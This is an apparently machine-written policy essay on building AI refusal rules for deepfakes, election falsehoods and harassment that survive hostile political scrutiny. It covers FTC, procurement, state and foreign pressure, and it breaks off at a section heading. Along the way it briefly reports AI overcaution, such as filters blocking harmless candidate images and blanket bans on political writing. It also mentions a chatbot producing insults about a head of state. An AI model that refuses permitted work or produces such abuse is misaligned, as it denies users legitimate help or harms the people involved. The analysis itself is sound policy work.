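# Writing AI refusal policies that withstand hostile political scrutiny

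## What a refusal policy is and what viewpoint neutrality means

A refusal policy is the set of rules an AI developer uses to decide which requests its model will decline, answer in part or answer with limits, along with the reasons for those rules. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish much of theirs. Most of the rules cause little argument, such as those against explaining how to make a nerve agent. The disputes concern a smaller group of rules on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people), false claims about elections, harassment and hateful content. A refusal under these rules can keep someone from making a political point, and that person may well suspect that the other party would have got an answer.

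A refusal can include some help. In September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company changed its preferred style from refusal to "safe completion", in which the model withholds the harmful part and helps with the rest. In one example in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user wants posts that will stir anti-government feeling among 18-to-25-year-olds in Britain by playing on their money worries. The approved answer declines to target that group and offers posts about personal finance and the British economy for a broad audience. Some users would call that help and others a polite refusal, so anyone who counts refusals has to decide first how to classify such answers.

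### Where a refusal comes from

Five layers lie between a request and what the user sees: the developer's usage policy, its behaviour specification, the model's trained behaviour, the system prompt, and separate input and output filters. Suppose a user asks a video-generating assistant for a realistic clip of a named candidate telling supporters, in her own voice, that she has left the race.

The usage policy is a contract with the customer. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, customers may not use a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Separate clauses bar impersonation, election interference and "demobilization", meaning efforts to keep people from voting. The clip probably breaks all of them. But a contract does not stop a model from producing anything, and the penalty for breaking it, losing the account, may come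 after the harm. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Bans Developer Of Bot That Impersonated US Congressman Dean Phillips* reports that a developer used OpenAI's technology to build a bot impersonating Phillips during his 2024 US presidential campaign, and that the bot already existed when OpenAI removed the account. The contract can also permit a request it would otherwise prohibit. If the candidate agrees to a synthetic video of herself, the likeness clause no longer applies, though OpenAI's limits on campaigning might.

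A behaviour specification describes how the model itself should act. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Next come OpenAI's system-level rules, then instructions from developers who build products on the model, then those from users, and last a set of guidelines that context alone can override. One root rule forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups, but permits persuasion written for a broad audience. This rule applies if the user wants the clip cut to frighten young voters in particular. If the user wants it for everybody, the refusal needs another basis, such as the rule against helping with unlawful conduct in a place where the law bans such fakes.

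OpenAI has since rearranged the document around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. It announced the new version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged.

By contrast, most of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, sets out considerations for the model to weigh, though it also includes a short list of absolute prohibitions. The blogger learntechmaury, in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, lists those prohibitions: mass-casualty weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, child sexual abuse material, help with an illegitimate seizure of extreme power, and a few more. Faking a candidate is not among them, so if Claude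 declined to write the script for the clip, it would generally be exercising judgment. A fixed rule can get the parody, the film scene and the media-literacy lesson wrong, and judgment handles them better. The drawback is that an outsider who doubts the result has no single rule to check it against, and must ask whether Claude would have decided the same way for the other party.

Neither kind of document is a program that the model runs. Developers have to train the conduct in, and training is inexact. Anthropic, in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), describes one method, "character training", which rewards the model for responses that reflect a chosen set of values and traits. A model trained by any method might still refuse a clearly labelled parody because it resembles a fraud, or produce the fraud because the user called it a film scene. In OpenAI's *Inside our approach to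 the Model Spec* (2026) the company gives four reasons why its models do not fully match its text:

- Training can lag behind a change in the text. OpenAI usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of the models on purpose.
- Training can teach the wrong behaviour by accident.
- No training process covers every situation that real users create.
- A model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, and then go wrong somewhere new.

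*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of test scenarios that OpenAI staff built to track the gap. The gap did not close with the October 2026 revision. OpenAI said then that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text and that it was exploring new training methods, according to *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 based on a Reuters story.

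The system prompt is a block of instructions that the company running a product places ahead of the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Anthropic uses one to give Claude explicit instructions on political neutrality in every conversation on Claude.ai, its own chat site. A news organisation that builds on another company's model could add a line forbidding any depiction of living politicians, and the model would then refuse such requests even if the developer's own rules allowed them. Prompts can also remove some refusals. Under OpenAI's ranking, a company running a comedy app may switch off the default against insulting people, because that default sits at the user level, but not the root rule on targeted political manipulation.

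Filters are separate programs, often called classifiers, that score a request or a finished output and can block it regardless of what the model would have done. Anthropic uses them to detect breaches of its election rules. OpenAI mentions blocking specific requests and monitoring for unusual activity, but places both outside the scope of the Model Spec. Such safeguards can be much blunter than the rules behind them. Before the 2024 elections, OpenAI wrote that its image generator DALL·E had guardrails to decline requests for pictures of real people, including candidates. A guardrail like that blocks the fake resignation, but also a harmless picture of the same candidate shaking hands at a county fair. It could also make a neutral rule partisan without anyone intending it. For example, if an engineer compiled a list of protected names from current officeholders, the party in power would get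 more protection.

A screenshot of a refusal doesn't show which layer produced it. A critic who reads a fair-minded rule and then sees a lopsided refusal may infer bad faith, when the cause was a training error or a crude filter. A developer who responds by pointing to the rule has not answered the complaint. A company can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, but retraining a model takes far longer, so a hurried concession to political pressure is likely to show up in the prompt first.

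### Content neutrality and viewpoint neutrality

The terms for judging whether a rule takes sides come from American constitutional law. A content-neutral rule applies regardless of subject matter. For example, a daily cap on the number of videos each user can make applies equally to cat videos and attack ads.

A viewpoint-neutral rule may single out a subject, but it treats every opinion on that subject the same. For example, OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" that advocates for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. This rule is viewpoint-neutral because it applies regardless of which candidate the material favours, though it is not content-neutral, because it covers only political material. A rule that barred only bulk messages attacking incumbents would be neither viewpoint-neutral nor content-neutral.

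A refusal policy as a whole cannot be content-neutral, because declining a request over what the output would contain is discriminating by content. A model that ignored content would have to treat a forged concession speech like a birthday greeting. A developer could hope to achieve viewpoint neutrality instead, but even that is harder than it looks. OpenAI's root rule on hateful content protects groups defined by race, religion, sexual orientation and similar traits. The examples in the 2025 Model Spec apply it in more than one political direction. The model should decline to list reasons for putting Christians into camps, and should decline to write "no white people" into a roommate advertisement. These examples treat groups symmetrically, but the rule still blocks the opinion that some group deserves contempt and allows the opposite opinion, so on a strict reading it is not viewpoint-neutral,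 however evenly the developer applies it.

In the United States, the First Amendment imposes these standards on governments but not on private companies. With narrow exceptions, Congress, the states and public universities may not punish speech for the opinion it expresses. A private developer could write speeches for one party and refuse to write them for the other, and the users it refused would have no First Amendment claim against it. The amendment may even help the developer, which can argue that decisions about its model's output are its own expression and that an official who dictates them is censoring it.

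A developer that adopts viewpoint neutrality is borrowing a standard from First Amendment law. This is reasonable, partly because lawyers have spent decades working out what the standard means in hard cases, and people of very different politics say they believe in it. Some customers also require something similar. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, a White House executive order of July 2025, allows US agencies to buy only language models that are "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers already describe their aims in similar language. Anthropic, for example, says it trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and analytical rigour. But no court will rule on whether a private refusal policy is neutral in the First Amendment sense, so developers have to devise their own tests, and their opponents will do the same.

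### Three ways to survive scrutiny

To a lawyer, a rule survives scrutiny if no court or agency can make the developer drop it or pay for keeping it. To an auditor, it survives if the model treats like cases alike even when an opponent picks the test cases. To an ordinary citizen, it survives if people who wanted what the model refused can accept the reason for the rule while still disliking the result.

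The First Amendment does not stop private parties from favoring one political side. An openly partisan refusal policy might therefore be quite safe from a constitutional challenge, but it would quickly fail any audit for even treatment.

The auditor's test is also harder to pass than it may look from a developer's own figures. In April 2026 Anthropic reported results on 600 election prompts, half of them harmful (such as requests for election misinformation) and half legitimate (such as requests for campaign content). Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, or about one error. In longer simulated conversations that imitated covert influence campaigns, the two models responded appropriately 94% and 90% of the time. Those are good results, but they don't show which side the errors hurt. Anthropic checks even-handedness separately, using prompts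 that express views from across the political spectrum. A model scores badly if it defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence. Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%.

A hostile auditor would ignore the developer's prompts and write matched pairs, two requests that differ only in political direction, then publish the pairs the model handled worst. Even if a model mishandled only one political request in 500, a service that received a million such requests a day would make 2,000 mistakes, and a patient auditor could collect a few dozen that all favoured the same side.

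Passing the audit does not guarantee acceptance either. OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messaging gives the same result whichever party's name appears in the request. OpenAI says it imposed the ban because society, including governments and civic groups, needs longer to adjust to AI. But a challenger who has three volunteers and hoped to use ChatGPT to write to ten thousand voters loses more from the ban than an incumbent with paid staff. She might accept OpenAI's reason anyway, or she might see the ban as protecting incumbents, and counting refusals can't settle which response is fair.

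Public acceptance of a rule also doesn't make the developer legally safe. Voters of every party might approve of a rule against fake resignation videos, but a government that disliked the developer could still try to cancel a contract or open an investigation. Whether it succeeded would depend on its powers and on the courts, and only indirectly on whether the public thought the rule was fair.

This report is about whether rules on deepfakes, election misinformation and harassment can rest on grounds that don't depend on anyone's political viewpoint, and whether those grounds hold when a government hostile to the rules takes power. It follows the order in which a developer would have to work: learning what a hostile government can do, studying which past policies companies reversed and why, choosing the reason for each rule, writing the rules, testing them for partisan asymmetry and deciding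 what any remaining asymmetry means, then publishing and defending the result. The best-documented pressure so far comes from the American right, but each test has to work equally well against pressure from the left and from governments in other countries, because a test that worked only against the American right would itself be partisan.

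## List the powers a hostile government can use

A government can pressure a developer over its refusals without passing a law about them. It can stop buying the company's products, accuse it of misleading customers or demand its internal records, and some governments can block the product. Different events trigger these powers, and the powers apply to different documents, which matters to anyone writing a refusal policy. The US federal government has gone furthest in its role as a customer.

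### Procurement

Executive Order 14319, the July 2025 order on "woke AI", requires federal agencies to buy only language models built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to prioritise accuracy and objectivity when answering factual questions, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids manipulating responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them.

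One of the three examples the White House gave of what it wanted to keep out was a model that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but accepted the same request for people of other races. This is a complaint about unequal treatment, which anyone can check by swapping the groups in the prompt. A viewpoint-neutral rule that the model followed consistently would have avoided it. The order's definition of DEI is a bigger problem because it counts the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as a fault, and has no matching list of ideas from the right. A developer whose model treated every opinion about systemic racism alike could still lose an argument with an official who read that definition literally.

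The order requires the official guidance to let vendors meet the neutrality principle by being open about their judgments, for example by disclosing the system prompt, the specification or evaluation results. A refusal rule that rests on a contestable value is therefore safer in a published document than in an unpublished filter setting. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke the principles and did not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the vendor must pay to remove the system.

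The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending, issued the guidance in December 2025 as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. In it, OMB's director, Russell Vought (2025), lists what agencies must request whenever they invite bids for a language model. The first item is the usage policy, which he calls the "acceptable use policy". The others are summary cards describing the model and how the developer tested it, user guides, and a channel for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

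If an agency thinks the planned use calls for more information, it may ask for items such as system prompts, the types of output that content moderation and safety filters restrict, and the results of bias tests, including tests with pairs of prompts on political topics. It may also ask about changes the developer made to comply with the regulations of any government other than the US federal one, such as Colorado or the European Union. Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

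These requests could let one official compare a developer's documents. The official could then notice, for instance, that the usage policy prohibits impersonating anyone but the image filter blocks only current officeholders. A developer who expects this scrutiny has to base the usage policy, the specification and the filter list on the same set of rules, and keep them consistent as they change.

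Vought also tells agencies to identify the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment". The stated purpose is to let an agency terminate a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. But under the False Claims Act, a contractor who knowingly makes a false statement that is material to a government payment can also owe three times the government's losses. Courts look at the facts to decide what is material, so the contract's label doesn't settle the question, but it gives a hostile prosecutor an initial argument. A sentence such as "our model treats all political viewpoints equally" is harmless on a company blog but could become evidence if it appears in a federal bid. "We test for refusal asymmetry each quarter and publish the results" is safer, provided the company does both.

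The memorandum does not cover national security systems or regulation of the private market, and it expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. It applies mainly to language models, although agencies buying image or voice generators should follow it where practicable, which brings in rules on deepfakes.

#### The GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, went further in March 2026 with its first draft of a standard AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The draft would give the government a licence to use a contractor's system for "any lawful Government purpose". The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The clause would override the vendor's own terms wherever the two conflicted.

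GSA left "discretionary" undefined. A rule that only applies a statute would presumably not count, so a model could still decline to help with a crime. OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messaging would count, because no federal law requires it. So would most refusals to depict a real person in a lawful but misleading scene. GSA also wrote that vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights. A vendor would therefore have had to switch off system-prompt instructions and filters but could have left trained refusals in place. This gave developers a reason to move their rules into training, where they are hardest to inspect and correct.

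The same draft would have let the government test a deployed system at any time with its own benchmarks for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content". GSA would not have had to show the vendor its questions or methods, and could have suspended use of the system until the vendor dealt with the problem. The draft repeated the executive order's ban on encoding ideological judgments but left out the exception for judgments that users can readily see. A developer who had relied on disclosure under the order would have lost that protection in the contract.

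The draft appeared soon after agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's products. The orders followed a dispute in which the Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). Contractors objected, and GSA deferred the clause and issued a revised version on 17 June, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The law firm Wiley confirms in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the revision removed the ban on discretionary refusals. The new licence covers only the purpose and scope of the contract. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that the government would have to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before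 terminating for cause, and that the clause caps what a vendor pays for decommissioning.

The revised clause kept the neutrality requirements and the rule that it overrides conflicting vendor policies. It would now also require a contractor to obtain an attestation of compliance from the model's developer, even if that developer never deals with the government directly. In August, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) and three other civil society groups welcomed the removal of the "all lawful purposes" term and asked GSA to drop the "unbiased AI" requirements too, which they called ill-defined. The clause was still a proposal when comments closed on 3 August 2026.

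In the June revision, GSA backed down on a term that had alarmed many contractors at once, for many reasons besides deepfakes and elections. That doesn't prove refusal policies are safe. The revision doesn't stop an individual agency from asking for the same term when a vendor is negotiating alone and wants the contract.

### Consumer protection

Consumer protection law applies to any developer that sells to the public, even one that avoids procurement rules by giving up government customers. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement that applies the ban on deception to how companies shape their models' answers.

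The proposal began with another presidential order, Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, which directed the FTC to explain how its powers bear on state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models". The order gave the commission 90 days, as Moriarty (2026) points out in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, and it published its proposal more than three months late. The FTC (2026) announced a 2-0 vote to seek comments, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, asked businesses and consumers for their experiences of "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

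#### The deception test

Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) describes the standard test, under which a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material. The commission's argument has to meet each requirement in order. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) examines in the most detail whether it does, and supports parts of the proposal.

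The FTC first argues that AI companies have told consumers, explicitly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. Its evidence includes slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "truth-seeking AI companion". Sayyed replies that most of this is puffery, vague boasting that deception law ignores because nobody takes it literally. He also objects that the FTC has combined different companies' advertisements into a single promise by the whole industry. The commission's own 1983 policy calls for outside evidence of what consumers understood, such as surveys, when an implied claim is not clear from the advertisement itself.

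The next question is whether the practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The FTC argues that people expect a system to pursue their objectives, so a company misleads them if it secretly designs the system to pursue others. The proposal cites a figure that users accept AI answers unchecked more than 90% of the time. This shows that people rely on the answers, but it is little evidence of how they think companies train models. Sayyed notes that the same users might well expect a balance between accuracy, safety, legality and tone. According to Spencer Fane, the FTC partly agrees, accepting that systems legitimately weigh goals such as brevity and relevance, and that a user may ask for something false on purpose, as in fiction.

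The deception must also be material, meaning likely to affect whether people buy a product or how they use it. The FTC reasons that consumers may pay for a product that does not work as advertised and rely on answers that are worse by design. Sayyed thinks the commission could prove materiality in a particular case but should not presume it for the whole industry, especially where the alleged distortion affects only some answers on contested topics. Rules on deepfakes, elections and harassment fit that description because most customers never encounter them.

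Wanting to protect voters is no defence for a company that misleads its customers. This is settled law, and Sayyed agrees with the FTC on it. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) explains that the FTC does not treat hallucinations, false answers that come from technical limits, as violations in themselves, though a company may get into trouble for misstating how often they happen. By the same logic, a lopsided refusal that came from a training error should be less legally risky for the developer than one that came from an instruction, but the developer would need records that show which it was.

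#### Which refusals the theory reaches

Footnote 40 is the part of the proposal that matters most for refusal policies. Sayyed reports that it exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect, such as fraud, defamation, true threats and child sexual abuse material. Exempting some refusals implies that others could count as steering.

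The exemption covers only part of each of the three disputed areas. It covers a refusal to write a death threat but not a refusal to write a cruel joke about a religious group, because American law protects most hateful speech. Using a cloned voice to ask a candidate's supporters for money is fraud, but a fake video of the same candidate making a foolish speech may be lawful, particularly if viewers can tell it is satire. On elections, the exemption is narrower than many developers would like, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a statement does not lose protection merely because it is false. A general rule against "election misinformation" would therefore fall mostly outside the exemption, while a rule against deceiving people about how to vote would have a stronger case for being covered.

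Safeguards for particular groups are the most exposed. Rozen and Godoy (2026) report in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that the FTC believes companies may violate Section 5 by training chatbots to avoid discriminating against specific groups. The FTC could apply the same view to a rule on hateful content if the developer defends the rule as protection for certain groups and doesn't tell users about it.

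For rules outside the exemption, the remedy is disclosure. The FTC writes that a company may avoid deception through "truthful, non-misleading representations about the aims of its model", in a passage reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). These statements must make clear that the company puts other objectives ahead of what the customer asked for or would expect. The company also cannot bury them in its terms of service, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). A usage policy three clicks from the chat window would probably not meet this standard.

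This favours open refusals over quiet ones. A user who reads "I can't make a realistic video of this candidate without her consent" knows what was withheld and why, while a user who asks for the strongest case against a ballot measure and gets a deliberately weak one doesn't. OpenAI's "safe completion" style can be open or quiet, depending on whether the model discloses what it left out. Developers can use the specification to require the model to tell users whenever it withholds something under a rule.

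#### Changes under political pressure

Inside Privacy says that changes could raise concerns under the FTC's proposed policy statement if they are made in response to political or public pressure, for ideological goals, or to avoid liability under state law. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) advises companies to record competing objectives and their decisions about steering a model.

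The Trump administration presumably had pressure from the left in mind, but the same reasoning covers a developer who quietly loosens a rule, or makes a model kinder to the president, because the White House complained. The developer's motive is irrelevant under this reasoning, and the change serves an aim that users did not request and were not told about. A later commission could use the current commission's theory to bring that case. Giving way to a government therefore gives a developer little lasting safety unless it announces the change and has a reason for it that would make sense to a different government.

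#### Colorado

State law can conflict with federal demands. Colorado's revised Artificial Intelligence Act, Senate Bill 26-189, became law in May 2026 and exposes AI companies to liability for discriminatory outcomes when customers use their systems. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). The FTC argues that a company might steer its model's outputs to avoid that liability, that doing so without telling users could be deceptive, and that complying with Colorado's law is no excuse. It adds that federal law overrides the state law where the two conflict.

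Sayyed thinks the conflict is mostly imaginary. He argues that a company deceives people when what it tells them differs from what it does, so it could adjust its model for Colorado, disclose the adjustment prominently, and satisfy both governments. He also doubts that a nonbinding policy statement can displace a state law, which is a question for courts. His legal argument seems right, but in practice a federal agency may use M-26-04 to ask the same company to list every change it made to comply with a state regulation. A hostile purchasing official can then use the disclosure that protects the developer from the FTC to find those changes.

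#### The critics

Opposition to the proposal came from groups that seldom agree. On the civil liberties side, *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF* (2026) opposes an accuracy standard for language models. Accuracy makes sense for a medical classifier because someone can look up the right diagnosis, but there is no such answer key for a language model's behaviour as a whole. A language model becomes useful only after post-training, when developers choose which answers to reward, so there is no unaltered version for the FTC to restore. The three groups compare the proposal to a rule requiring newspapers either to drop an undisclosed ideology or to carry a prominent disclaimer that satisfies a federal agency.

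Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not appoint itself "the arbiter of truth". They also object that the FTC's examples, such as correcting "historical injustices" or pursuing "equity", mark one side of a political argument as suspect. They fear jawboning, or informal government pressure on private speakers, because a vague standard lets officials threaten companies without having to win a case.

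R Street, a free-market think tank, is more sympathetic to the administration's aims. Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"*, want Washington to curb state AI laws and think Colorado overstepped. But they distinguish a state that forces an ideology on a company from a company that chooses one, which they consider its right. They argue that enforcing the policy would amount to policing ideology, because officials would have to judge whether a model's outputs matched the company's declared values. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also shares the FTC's worry about state laws and urges it to use Section 5 with restraint.

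Purnell and Thierer expect future administrations to turn the power to their own political ends, and so does the other camp, the civil liberties groups. They imagine a later commission declaring that a model's answers on climate science or vaccine safety suppress accuracy, and promise to oppose that too. I find this the most useful objection for a developer because it suggests testing whether a rule's wording would hold up if its readers had the opposite politics.

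The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal at the end of August. Its final status has limited importance because a policy statement announces how an agency reads existing law. The FTC could bring a case on this theory without a policy statement, and a court could reject the theory even with one in place. A first violation of Section 5 usually leads to an order to change the practice, and a company that breaks the order can be fined more than $50,000 per violation. The commission can demand documents long before it obtains an order.

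### Investigations

An investigation can hurt a company that has broken no law, because the company has to hire lawyers, spend time and release internal messages to answer it. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He asked for their communications with the Biden administration about restricting what AI models take in or produce, to learn whether officials had pushed the companies to censor lawful speech. The letters were requests, but a committee can follow a request with a subpoena, and Congress can hold in contempt anyone who defies one.

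Jordan was asking where the rules came from. Suppose a developer adopted a sound, even-handed rule on election deepfakes the day after a White House official called, and its files contained the official's email but no reasoning of its own. The rule would look like a government order. A dated memo setting out the harm, the alternatives and the reason for the choice would be much better evidence than an explanation written after the letter arrived. The memo should also record any contact with officials of either party, because investigators are likely to find it anyway.

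State attorneys general can demand a company's internal records over a few chatbot answers. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after reading that chatbots had put Donald Trump last when a user asked them to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey suggested that the answers might violate Missouri's consumer protection law. He demanded internal records about suppressing or down-ranking material to produce a "deliberately curated response". Microsoft got a letter even though its Copilot chatbot had declined to give a ranking.

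This was a weak legal theory, because the question asked for an opinion, and a ranking of presidents is neither true nor false in the way that a claim about a car's mileage is. Still, one prompt was enough to trigger a demand for internal documents, and refusing to answer did not protect Microsoft. A developer can't write a rule that prevents every embarrassing answer, but it can make sure that its internal documents describe rules in the same terms as its public ones. Whichever president it was about, an engineer's note that reads "block this, it makes the president look bad" would do more damage than any ranking.

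### Pressure to refuse more

A government can also use consumer protection law against a company whose model refuses less than the company promised. Sayyed points to recent FTC actions over specific claims that companies allegedly could not support, such as that an AI product replaces a lawyer or detects weapons. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for children, or that it blocks fake videos of candidates, could lead to a similar case. A state attorney general could also bring such a case under a consumer protection law like the one Bailey cited.

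A complaint over safety claims is much like the theory in the FTC's July proposal, since both allege that a company misdescribed its product to the public. The proposal concerns restrictions that a company conceals, while a safety-claims case concerns protections that it advertises but does not deliver. If a developer answers a complaint about concealed restrictions by removing safeguards that its website still advertises, it supplies evidence for a safety-claims case. The only text that is safe against both is an accurate description of what the model declines, how reliably it does so, and where it fails.

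### Governments outside the United States

Some governments can act against an answer directly, without arguing that it misled consumers. In July 2025 a Turkish court ordered a block on content from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, after it produced insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, among others. Prosecutors in Ankara opened an investigation. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey that carries up to four years in prison.

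The case shows a weakness in using legality as a ground for refusing. A policy of declining whatever the law forbids is often neutral within one country, but in Turkey it would stop the model from writing abuse about the head of state that it would freely write about an opposition leader or a US president. A rule based on legality has to state which country's law applies, to which users, and whether the developer will follow a law that favours one side.

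India's government briefly tried prior approval in 2024. In February, Google's Gemini chatbot answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and a minister said publicly that the answer broke Indian law. On 1 March, the technology ministry advised platforms to seek the government's permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users, and to make sure their models did not threaten the integrity of elections. It dropped the permission requirement two weeks later, after the industry complained. During those two weeks, a developer would have had to present its election rules to the governing party's ministers just before a general election.

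The table sets out what each power requires of a developer. The entries for the GSA clause and the FTC describe proposals.

| Power | Trigger | Document demanded | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal purchasing (Order 14319, M-26-04) | A bid, a contract renewal or a report of a biased output | Usage policy and model cards; on request, system prompts, filter categories and prompt-pair results | Loss of the contract and the cost of removing the system |
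| GSA clause (June 2026 draft) | A language model processes government data under a GSA contract | Developer's attestation of compliance and supporting documentation | Termination after notice and a chance to fix the problem; capped removal costs |
| FTC, Section 5 (July 2026 proposal) | Undisclosed steering away from what users expect | Marketing claims, disclosures and records of design decisions | An order to change the practice; fines for breaking the order |
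| Congressional inquiry (2025) | Suspicion that officials pressed companies to censor | Communications with officials | Subpoena, then contempt for defying it |
| State consumer law, over bias (Missouri, 2025) | An answer unfavourable to a politician | Internal records on suppressing or curating answers | Court orders and civil penalties |
| Consumer law, over safety claims | A specific claim about safeguards that the company cannot support | The evidence behind the claim | Orders to change the practice; civil penalties under state law |
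| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 (from January 2027) | A discriminatory outcome when a customer uses the system | Records that the attorney general requests | Up to $20,000 per violation |
| Turkish courts and prosecutors (2025) | An answer that insults the president | None | Blocked content and criminal investigation |
| Indian advisory (March 2024) | Release of an under-tested model | Application for permission, until the ministry dropped it | Legal action against the platform |

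## Study which past policies were reversed, and why

Since 2023 several large technology companies have loosened rules that conservatives called partisan, while leaving other rules alone under the same governments. Comparing the rules they loosened with those they kept can help a developer choose reasons for its own refusal policy. Much of the evidence comes from social networks and video sites, which moderated political speech long before chatbots could write it. These platforms act on something a person has already published, so their decisions are not quite refusals, but the companies defended them on similar grounds.

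### How to record a reversal

To compare one reversal with another, someone has to write down the same facts about each:

- the exact wording before and after, with the date of the announcement and the date the change took effect
- the ground of the old rule
- the reason the company gave for the change
- political events nearby, including lawsuits, contracts and official letters
- any new evidence about the harm the rule addressed, or about what the rule cost users

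Anthropic's 2025 change to its political rules is a good example to study because the company keeps its old policies online. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from June of that year, barred customers from using Claude to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position" or to lobby officials. Read literally, this ruled out using Claude to write a school-board candidate's leaflet or a letter to a legislator about a bus route.

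Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), announced on 15 August and effective a month later, narrowed the ban to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes, or target voters and campaigns. Anthropic made the change because users had said the blanket ban also got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. It said it had adopted the ban because nobody knew how AI-generated content would affect democratic processes, and that it still took those risks seriously. The announcement included no data on harm or on how many legitimate requests the ban had blocked.

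The entry for political events looks more suspicious, but the company's explanation still fits the change better than appeasement does. The White House had issued its order on "woke AI" three weeks before the announcement, and Anthropic had offered Claude to the federal government for $1 three days before it. But the order was aimed at ideological judgments in a model's answers, and letting customers write campaign leaflets does nothing about those. Democrats could also use the new freedom as easily as Republicans.

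Old policy wording is harder to find when a company edits a page and keeps no archive. Open Terms Archive, the public project that published *Pinterest expands definition of prohibited political advertisement* (2025), logs dated changes to the terms of many services. The *Social Media Election Policy Tracker* from Pitt Cyber, the University of Pittsburgh's cyber institute, is a timeline of platform decisions about elections. A developer should also save copies of its own policies, including filter settings and system prompts, which no outside archive will have.

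### Why timing alone proves little

Suppose a researcher counts any political event within 60 days before or after a policy change as "nearby". Each event then covers 120 days, so three well-spaced events cover almost the whole year. The United States had more than three in 2025. By that definition, nearly every policy change in the country would look like a response to pressure, including routine changes that a company makes every year.

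An election result and a policy change can also have the same cause. If millions of people grow tired of content moderation, some of them will vote for a candidate who attacks it, and some will complain to the company that moderates them or stop using its product. An executive who loosens the rules after the election could be responding to the new president, to the customers, or to both.

The absence of a demand doesn't prove that a company changed a rule independently. A company that expects trouble may change the rule before anyone asks, leaving no letter for a researcher to find.

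Some evidence is better than timing for judging whether political pressure led a company to change a policy. Pressure is a more likely cause if the change gives officials what they had asked for, or if it applies only in the country where they hold power even though the company's stated reason would apply everywhere. It is a less likely cause if the company had already taken steps in the same direction under a different government. Sometimes an executive says that politics mattered.

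### Rules about what is true

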